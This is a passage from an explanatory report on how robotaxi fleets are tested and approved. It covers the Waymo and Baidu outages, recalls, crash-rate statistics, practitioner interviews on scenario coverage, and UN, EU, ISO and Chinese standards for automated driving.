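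In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes that some robotaxis in the pictures from that evening were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suspects that operators in general have poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could lengthen delays beyond what a shortage of staff would cause.

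### How a queue builds up

An invented example shows how a small rise in requests can cause a large delay. Suppose a fleet's remote assistants can answer 30 requests a minute and the cars normally send 10. A power cut then raises the number to 60 a minute for 10 minutes:

Requests waiting = (60 − 30) × 10 = 300

Delay for the next car = 300 ÷ 30 = 10 minutes

When requests fall back to 10 a minute, the staff can reduce the backlog by 20 a minute, so they need another 15 minutes to clear it. If the requests arrive evenly, the delay depends on their number as follows.

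| Requests per minute | Waiting after 10 minutes | Delay for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | None |
| 30 | 0 | None |
| 40 | 100 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 60 | 300 | 10 minutes |

Up to 30 requests a minute cause no problems, but above that rate the queue grows until the surge ends. This would explain why the cars in San Francisco kept operating for five hours and then got stuck within an hour. Requests rose at about sunset, so darkness may have increased the software's uncertainty, though spreading congestion could have had the same effect.

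As in the earlier example of 1,000 cars and 50 assistants, a test of a single vehicle would not produce this queue, because it involves only one request. Repeating the test a thousand times would not produce it either, because the cars in separate runs do not share a control room.

A tester could still script a ten-minute delay before a reply. The test would show a car stopped in a junction, and a developer could then write a better rule for unanswered requests, which would help regardless of the cause of the delay. But the tester needs a reason to try a delay that long, and a calculation like the one above can provide it.

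Waymo attributes the problem to the growth of its fleet. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), also saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars. A safeguard that works for a small fleet can therefore become a hazard as the fleet grows, even if the software and the scenarios it has passed stay the same.

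By February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars worldwide, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). To reduce the number of requests, the company can now tell its cars that a region has lost power, so that they need not ask for help at dark signals, according to its product director in Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the invented example, halving the requests would prevent the queue without any extra staff. However, the change also removes a human check at junctions where the cars had been unsure.

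The remedy also addresses only power cuts. An earthquake could fill the streets with rubble and people as well as cutting the power, and the cars would then face situations the remedy doesn't cover. Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls for rules requiring backup remote operations.

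### Baidu, Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Much less is certain about the stoppage in Wuhan, where the Chinese company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports a police statement that people began calling the emergency line at about 8:57 pm about several Apollo Go cars stopped on the road. According to the statement, all passengers got out safely, nobody was hurt, and a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system failure".

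A traffic officer said the outage in Wuhan affected at least 100 cars, in a video from the news outlet The Paper cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Baidu's driverless fleet in the city at more than 1,000, so the officer's figure would be up to a tenth of it.

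The explanation that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers also comes from the press. Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* whose car had stopped on an elevated ring road. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the problem to a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a driving software failure. By July, a column on the Chinese news site ifeng was presenting the lost connection as established fact, adding that it had triggered a rule to stop on the spot.

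Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu had still not disclosed it in early September, when the finance site FintecDaily reported that the service had partly restarted in the suburbs. Lost communication is a plausible explanation, but neither the company nor the government has confirmed it.

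If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, a test with one car could have revealed half of the problem. A tester could cut the connection on a simulated ring road and watch the car stop in its lane. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the pass criterion, because a stable stop meets the definition of a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that the definition does not require the risk to be minimal in any objective sense. Zhu thinks the cars should have pulled over, and a draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle a lost connection on their own.

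The number of cars that stopped together was also a problem. Drivers can usually get round one stationary car with its hazard lights on, but a hundred on a city's main roads cause jams and further collisions. Videos from that evening showed other vehicles running into some of the stranded cars. A library that scores each stop separately gives the hundredth the same score as the first. If something other than a lost connection caused the stops, such as a faulty server command, even the test with a cut connection would have missed it.

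### Recalls for familiar situations

The three incidents are memorable partly because they are unusual. Waymo's recalls concern much more ordinary things. (For an ADS, a recall normally means a software update, and the cars stay in service or return to it quickly.)

In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that had let some cars illegally pass stopped school buses (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). The cars had kept passing buses after an earlier software fix, and federal accident investigators were looking into the matter in January 2026.

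Waymo's flooded-road recall of May 2026 covered 3,791 systems. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the software might slow the car but then drive it into standing water on higher-speed roads. The software had probably reacted to something ahead, since the car slowed, but then chosen the wrong response. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure until it had a permanent remedy.

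A month later, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. It restricted freeway driving in the meantime (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

Both problems returned in some form in November. On November 17, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after what the company called recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 service areas.

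The next day, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). These were city streets, so the fault may differ from the one behind the recall. The episode shows that an operator can manage a hazard by narrowing the ODD, but this depends on getting every car off the road before conditions change.

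### Rare events and common ones handled badly

Emergency scenes, like school buses, floods and roadworks, are easy for testers to foresee. On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about what he called a clear pattern. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) states that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and classes the inability to handle them as a functional insufficiency, the term ISO 21448 uses for an inadequate design.

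The letter did not open a formal investigation, and Waymo declined to comment on it, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*. Driverless cars had already hindered first responders more than 50 times by August 2023, according to a court filing by the city of San Francisco, available from its transport agency, SFMTA.

Morrison's point holds even if emergency scenes are rare per kilometre. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week. If one ride in 10,000 passed an active emergency scene (a rate invented for illustration), the fleet would have over 40 such encounters a week.

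The remedy for a failure depends on how common the event is. Someone must find an example of a rare event before the developer can write a test for it, but the developer already has recordings of common events and can write those tests today. When a fleet keeps failing at a common event, the weakness is more likely to be in the tests within a category, the criterion for passing them, or the decision to deploy despite the results.

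"Construction zone" is too broad a category for a scenario library. It can cover a row of cones beside an open lane, a lane that workers are shifting by hand, and a closed freeway. A library with ten examples of the cones has full tag-based coverage at n = 10, even if it contains no test of a closed freeway. The recall suggests that Waymo's software did not handle all construction zones alike.

Remote assistance is an imperfect backup in common situations too. Seven companies told US Senator Edward Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. His office says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. A scenario library in which the simulated remote assistant is always right would not test whether a car ignores dangerous advice.

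### Crash rates

The crash record is good despite these failures. A Waymo representative told the hearing in March 2026 that the company's cars in San Francisco have had 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers. In a letter to the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo explains that it calculates the crash rate of its driverless cars and compares it with a human benchmark for surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026 and had passed 200 million miles in total by August.

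The precision of such a percentage depends on the number of crashes it is based on. Suppose human drivers would have had 50 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had six (both figures are invented), a reduction of 88%. Chance could easily have made the six a little higher or lower. A standard calculation puts the true reduction between 74% and 96% with 95% confidence, and even 74% would be a large improvement.

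Baidu (2026) uses a different measure, reporting one airbag deployment per 14.4 million km of driverless travel. Given its reported total of more than 240 million driverless km, that rate implies about 17 deployments. Baidu does not compare the rate with one for human drivers in the same cities, so it is harder to interpret than Waymo's.

Low crash rates are strong evidence that an ADS handles the situations that cause most crashes, such as a driver ahead who brakes or a car that fails to give way. Most scenario libraries consist largely of these same situations. Developers also used road driving, simulation and other methods, so the rates do not show how much the libraries contributed. But the rates count against any claim that testing on known scenarios leaves a car generally unsafe.

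Fleet crash rates are much weaker evidence about rare events than about common ones. If a type of event has never occurred in 200 million miles, the formula for missing scenario types gives an upper limit on its rate of 3 ÷ 200 million, or one per 67 million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week could still meet such an event about three times a year.

For failures that affect a whole fleet, the number of miles is the wrong thing to count, for the same reason that a developer has to count power cuts and not scenarios. Imagine a fleet with 20 serious crashes a year over a distance on which human drivers would have 100. Its record is 80% better than theirs. Now add a shared fault that strikes once in ten years on average and causes 300 serious crashes in one evening:

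Long-run average = 20 + 300 ÷ 10 = 50 crashes a year

The true reduction is 50%, but there is about a 61% chance that a given five-year period contains no such evening, in which case the recorded reduction would still be 80%.

No publicly recorded incident comes close to that evening. The imaginary fleet would still be safer than human drivers on average, which is a serious argument for deployment. But a city may judge 300 crashes in one night differently from 300 spread over a decade, because that many in one night would overwhelm its hospitals. Operators also have little basis for estimating how often such evenings would occur until the first one happens. Even then, the true rate could be anything from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times as high.

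Crash rates also miss other kinds of harm, such as a patient waiting 40 minutes longer for an ambulance or a hundred-car stoppage in which no airbag deploys. The comparison for surface streets leaves out freeways, where the construction-zone recall arose. In the Cruise case, the robotaxi hit the woman first with its bumper and then with its wheels, and then dragged her, all of which counts as one crash with one injury. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise's cars and pedestrians, of which only five ended in a collision. No one could have predicted from that ratio that a car might drive off with a person underneath.

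### What an incident proves about a scenario library

Companies seldom publish their scenario libraries, so outsiders cannot look up whether a given situation was in one. An incident is compatible with several explanations:

- The library did not contain the situation.
- It contained a simplified version, which the software passed.
- It contained the situation with a poor criterion for passing, such as accepting any stable stop.
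- The software failed the test, and the developer accepted the risk or relied on a safeguard that later failed.

Waymo and Cruise had both planned for the general type of event involved in their San Francisco incidents, so a missing category of scenario does not explain those incidents. Waymo had a rule for unlit traffic signals, and its cars crossed thousands of them. Cruise had planned for collisions, since its software distinguished side impacts from frontal ones. It is not known what else their tests contained. Similarly, a fleet that avoids trouble does not necessarily have a good scenario library, because its software may cope well with unfamiliar situations or it may have been lucky.

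Operators are also reluctant to release the data outsiders need. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused in January 2026 to give the number of stops during the power cut. The company published the figure three weeks later. At the hearing in March, its representatives would not say how long the stranded cars had obstructed traffic. None of the seven companies that answered Markey disclosed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate how close a fleet normally runs to the point where a queue forms.

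Researchers could learn more by sorting all reported ADS crashes into a public catalogue, such as the 68 types of conflict that Yildiz and colleagues used. Crashes that fit no type would reveal gaps in the catalogue, and many crashes of one type would point to a familiar situation that the software handles badly. Parashar and Fan took a step toward this by grouping crash reports, but they included only crashes that their simulator could easily reproduce.

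Such a study would depend on what companies report. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA about the crash of 2 October left out the dragging. A researcher using them would have classified the crash as a car hitting a pedestrian, a type that every catalogue already contains. Most of the stops in San Francisco and Wuhan would not appear in the data because the cars didn't hit anything.

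## How developers and approval bodies judge that a scenario set is sufficient

Before any of these fleets carried passengers, engineers and managers at its developer had to decide that the company had tested enough. In the European Union, an approval authority must then agree, while US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

### Interviews with nine practitioners

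Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine people who develop or test ADSs, each at a different company, in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. Five of the companies were large vehicle manufacturers, and the smallest had at most ten employees. The interviews lasted about an hour and followed nine open questions. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts without a fixed list of topics, then grouped the labels into themes, which gave 13 challenges in four areas.

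| Area | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Incomplete coverage; unrealistic generated scenarios; databases less varied than real traffic |
| Simulation and deployment | Differences between simulation and reality; the difficulty of testing perception; software that behaves differently once it runs in the car |
| Running the tests | Unstable systems; failures that engineers cannot reproduce; slow or incomplete access to vehicle data; too little time and equipment |
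| Judging the results | Unclear acceptance criteria; weak safety arguments for systems that learn from data; no public benchmarks |

The interviewees knew several ways to enlarge a scenario library, such as adding road recordings and using AI to find new combinations. But none reported an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient or when generated scenarios are realistic enough.

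They still have to stop testing at some point, and they gave various reasons for doing so. Some look at coverage measures or compare the results with requirements they set before the tests began. Two rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear. Two others said that time and resources also affect how much they test.

Two of Song and colleagues' interviewees described a rule based on data saturation, which allows a release once the company has collected enough driving data and the vehicle still behaves as expected. One described staged releases with mileage targets, and the other said it was hard to know how much road driving is enough. Hauer and colleagues' formula can provide a number, but only after someone has chosen how rare a missing scenario type may be. Song and colleagues don't report anyone making that calculation.

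One interviewee sets out the evidence in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim such as "this vehicle is safe" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The diagram makes gaps in the argument easier to see, but it does not define "safe enough" for the claim at the top. The interviewee thought that defining it might need ethical, legal and organisational judgement.

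Researchers have heard similar complaints for years. Song and colleagues cite two studies from 2022. Beringhoff and others identified 31 testing challenges from interviews with experts, and Lou and others compared academic research with what companies needed. Two 2024 studies, also led by Song, dealt specifically with scenario-based testing.

Interviews are one of the few ways to learn how companies make these decisions. They show what practitioners do and worry about, but not whether their tests work. Song and colleagues did not observe testing or inspect test results, and they found seven of their nine interviewees through their own contacts. None of the nine was in the United States, where Waymo operates its fleet.

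The sample is also too small to establish that no company has a method. If 28% of companies had one, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about one time in 20 (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Employees might also not disclose a method that their employer regards as a trade secret. The finding is more convincing alongside the research on coverage metrics, which has not produced an agreed threshold either.

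None of the 13 challenges concerns failures among several automated vehicles. That fits the low priority practitioners gave the subject in *From Research to Practice*, but most of these interviewees work for manufacturers, which have less reason than a robotaxi operator to think about a large fleet sharing one control room.

### The UN's multi-pillar method

No single test is adequate, so regulators combine several kinds of evidence. GRVA, a United Nations working party on automated vehicles, developed a method that starts from a catalogue of scenarios and adds five "pillars": simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring of vehicles in service. De Gelder and colleagues note that the method requires the test scenarios to cover the operational design domain (ODD) adequately.

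Each pillar can serve as a check on another. For example, a developer might simulate 10,000 versions of a cut-in and then stage 20 of them on a track with a real car. If the car brakes later on the track than in the simulator, the other 9,980 results are in doubt too. Road tests expose the car to cut-ins that nobody arranged. Auditors examine how the developer chose the 10,000 versions, and monitoring later shows whether real drivers cut in more sharply than the developer assumed.

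In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two sets of rules built on this method. One, a Global Technical Regulation, has no direct force in any country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that has signed the relevant agreement should start a process to put some or all of the regulation into national law, or give notice that it cannot.

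The other is UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July 2026 that they had six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the general standard, an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

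Regulation 185 requires the manufacturer to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The clause sets no threshold, so the manufacturer chooses both the measure and the score it must reach. It must then justify those choices to an assessor, who judges whether they are reasonable.

The small library of cut-ins and braking cases described earlier scored from 35% to 83% on the same metric, depending on how many examples of each pair the tester required. A manufacturer that required one example of each pair and set a target of 80% would meet it even though the library had no cut-ins in darkness. An alert assessor would object, but only if they could see the table of counts.

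A legal threshold may be no better. If the law demanded 95% coverage, a manufacturer could reach it by widening the bins or dropping tags that are hard to cover. Until someone shows that a particular score predicts safety on the road, asking manufacturers to justify a target is more defensible than fixing one, but two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same library. The UN group is preparing guidance to make assessors more consistent. The guidance was still a draft when GRVA scheduled it for its September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

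Regulation 185 addresses one weakness of simple coverage counts by allowing coverage to be measured on the abilities the vehicle demonstrates in a test, as well as on the scenarios that go into it. A lane-change test in which the car never changes lanes would count towards scenario coverage but not towards ability coverage. Assessors must also look at the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests, so a developer can fill a gap in one with evidence from another.

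Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in calling this the first regulation to require proof of ODD coverage and in saying that miles driven are not evidence. EU authorities have had to check for "reasonable coverage" since 2022, although manufacturers did not have to name a metric and a target. Road tests remain one of the pillars of assessment, and they can expose a vehicle to situations that no scenario describes.

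For unknown scenarios, the regulation requires evidence of reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions and events, including some at and beyond the limits of the ODD. The manufacturer must draw scenarios from data, expert knowledge and random methods. Whether coverage is sufficient therefore depends on what counts as foreseeable, and people disagree about that. Cruise's staff and Koopman, for example, disagreed about whether the October 2023 crash was foreseeable. An assessor applying this kind of rule would have to decide which view was right before the crash happened.

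### EU Regulation 2022/1426

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of the ADS in fully automated vehicles that serve a fixed area or route, or park themselves. For individual scenarios it is exact. As under Regulation 157, the vehicle must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if the car was visible for long enough beforehand and the time to collision is above a minimum:

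Minimum time to collision = v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the braking the vehicle can achieve (6 m/s² if everyone on board is seated and belted), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it needs to reach full braking. In the cut-in described at the start, the gap closes at 4 m/s, so the minimum is 4 ÷ 12 + 0.1 + 0.15, or 0.58 seconds. That cut-in began with 3.5 seconds available, so the vehicle would be expected to avoid a collision.

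The regulation's wording is much looser for the whole set of scenarios than for a single scenario. Authorities must check that the manufacturer's plans are robust, for example through "reasonable coverage of chosen scenarios". They "may" set minimum coverage thresholds to assess results, but the regulation does not supply any. The authority's own test cases must "provide sufficient test coverage for all scenarios, test parameters and environmental influences", but the regulation does not define "sufficient".

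The only number for overall safety is in a footnote, which suggests an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for bringing an ADS to market. By the formula for rare events, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours without a death. A thousand vehicles driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years to drive that long. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new vehicle therefore has to rely mainly on scenarios and argument. It must also show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that the ADS does not increase the overall risk compared with manual driving.

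The regulation lists a minimum set of scenarios and requires manufacturers to add others "to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations" and to document how they generated them. Parameters for critical scenarios should not be limited to values already in databases. That advice would have helped with the cases selected from the highD recordings, which lacked hard braking.

The authority, not the manufacturer, chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature for its tests, which makes it harder to tune software to a known list. The rules on compound events are weaker. The search for critical scenarios "can benefit" from combining weather, road features and other road users, but no level of t-way coverage is required. An appendix gives examples of what to consider, including animals that stand in the lane or move into it. The riderless horse would therefore fit these examples,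 although none describes an animal coming towards the car along its own lane.

Approval combines these scenarios with other checks:

1. The authority examines the safety concept, which explains how the vehicle deals with hazards, and makes spot checks to see whether the manufacturer has really implemented it.
2. It audits the safety management system, the procedures by which the company finds and corrects risks. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years.
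3. It conducts or witnesses a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road. Simulation can support these tests but cannot replace them.
4. The manufacturer shows that its simulations are credible by comparing them with physical tests.
5. Once vehicles are in use, the manufacturer reports safety-relevant events.

The regulation covers some of the problems seen in San Francisco. If a vehicle depends on remote staff, the scenarios must include "failures and traffic hazards stemming from the corresponding remote capabilities". Authorities must check scenarios such as connection problems and the absence of the remote operator. The tests must also confirm that a vehicle does not disrupt traffic, for instance by stopping in its lane too often.

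All these scenarios concern one vehicle, so they would not reveal a queue for remote staff. Depending on the assessor, an authority could still ask about such a queue, because the manufacturer's hazard analysis must cover problems with the remote operator and lost connections.

A rule can also lead to the wrong response. After an accident, the ADS must aim to stop and perform a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition. Cruise's car stopped and then pulled over for much the same purpose, with a woman underneath it. The EU definition of the manoeuvre requires a "safe condition", which ought to exclude this, but the car would have passed a test that recorded only whether it stopped and then reached the edge of the road.

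An amendment that took effect in March 2026 removed the limit on how many vehicles manufacturers can have approved with automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

### ISO 34502 to 34505 and UL 4600

Much of the method behind these rules comes from voluntary standards. ISO 34502 gives a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, which de Gelder and colleagues describe as organised around perception, planning and control. ISO 34503 sets out how to specify an ODD, ISO 34504 provides tags for sorting scenarios, and ISO 34505 covers evaluating scenarios and deriving test cases from them.

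These four standards set out a process. Their main benefit for coverage is a common vocabulary, because developers who use the same tags can at least compare their counts. De Gelder and colleagues suggest taking the tags for their own metric from ISO 34504 when the ODD follows ISO 34503. However, a shared list of tags can still omit something, and every developer who relies on it will then omit it too. The scheme also describes traffic around one ego vehicle, so a queue for remote assistance is hard to express.

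UL 4600, a standard from the US safety organisation UL, is built around the safety case, which is the developer's argument that the system is safe. The standard lists topics that the argument must address but leaves the choice of tests and pass marks to the developer. Because some hazards are unknown, it also calls for checking the argument after deployment, using indicators that show when an assumption has failed. For example, a developer might claim that remote staff answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds. Tracking that percentage as the fleet grows could reveal a developing queue before any car blocks a junction, but only if the developer had thought to include the claim in the safety case.

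The newer ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on the design, testing and post-deployment safety of Level 3 and 4 automated driving systems. It exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*.

### China's mandatory standard and US plans

China published a binding standard, GB 44721:2026, in July 2026, following an earlier draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new types of vehicle with Level 3 or 4 systems from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the standard builds on the UN's pillars but adds standardised test scenarios.

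Standardised scenarios make results comparable, and one of Song and colleagues' interviewees said the industry lacked such comparability. They also give every manufacturer the same list to prepare for, so a pass shows that the vehicle meets a common minimum. Evidence about anything outside the list has to come from the other pillars.

The 2026 draft of the standard would also have required a vehicle to handle a loss of communications on its own. The rule applies to each vehicle separately, but it also matters for fleets. If lost communication caused the Wuhan stoppage, cars that could reach the roadside without help would have obstructed traffic far less. The rule would not help against a shared fault in the driving software, because every car would make the same mistake.

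The United States has no equivalent yet. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced work on a first national performance standard, with a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE consortium. On the same day, before that standard was in place, NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. GlobalAutoRegs records that by October NHTSA had listed possible chapters for new guidance, including safety cases, testing methods, remote assistance and monitoring. Such guidance is not binding, and the list does not set a coverage threshold.

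A bill in Congress comes closer to regulating a fleet as a whole. The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced after NHTSA's July letter on emergency scenes, would require operators to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds. Authorities could also order driverless vehicles to avoid an area, and operators would have two minutes to comply. City staff had no such guarantee during the San Francisco power cut. Both requirements would apply even if nobody had predicted the cause of the emergency, so they are useful for events that no scenario library contains. A tester could check both with a fleet-wide drill.

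### Monitoring after deployment

Any approach that relies on a safety case needs a way to discover whether the argument was wrong. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to have processes for updating vehicles and for managing safety gaps that emerge after registration. One interviewee in Song and colleagues' study expects vehicle logs to feed continuously into further testing, so that the scenario library grows as the fleet does.

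A commercial fleet encounters rare events sooner than a test fleet because it drives farther each day. If an event happens once in 10 million km, a test fleet driving 20,000 km a day would encounter it every 500 days on average, while a commercial fleet driving 1 million km a day would encounter it every ten days. The commercial fleet also encounters events that nobody would have thought to simulate, and a single software update can protect every car from a repeat.

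The objection is that the public is exposed to the hazard while the manufacturer learns about it. How many people that affects depends on the size of the fleet and the speed of the remedy. If a hazard occurs λ times per kilometre, the fleet drives F kilometres a day, and the developer needs D days to find and install a remedy after the first event, then on average:

Events before the remedy = 1 + λ × F × D

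For a hazard that occurs once in 10 million km and takes 30 days to correct, the results are:

| Fleet distance per day | Average wait for the first event | Events before the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 100 days | 1.3 |
| 1 million km | 10 days | 4 |
| 10 million km | 1 day | 31 |

The operator of a small fleet learns about the hazard later but with much less harm, which is a strong argument for growing in stages. An operator can also reduce D by keeping its cars out of the conditions where the hazard arises while it works on a remedy, as Waymo did on freeways. But staged growth cannot expose every hazard in advance. The smallest fleet in the table would take 27 years on average to encounter an event that occurs once in a billion kilometres.

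The formula also assumes that the first event involves one car. When a power cut or server failure stops a hundred cars at once, the first event is already the large one. This is why Koopman's demand that operators prove in advance that they can handle an earthquake is justified. Monitoring helps with such failures only if it tracks warning signs, such as how long remote staff take to answer on an ordinary busy evening.

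Much therefore depends on what the vehicles record. The EU regulation lists 17 kinds of occurrence, including detected collisions, emergency manoeuvres, and requests to and from remote operators, each with a time accurate to one second. An operator could combine these records across a fleet to see whether response times lengthen as the number of cars grows. The list is less suited to mistakes the vehicle does not detect. A car that passes a stopped school bus without braking hard or hitting anyone may trigger none of the 17, so the operator would have to learn of it from a camera on the bus or a complaint.

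Even when a vehicle's record is complete, engineers may have trouble getting it. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees described difficulty obtaining full logs from vehicles in other regions, and rules on sending data across borders can require local data centres. In May 2026, the UN group still listed the practical implementation of monitoring as further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
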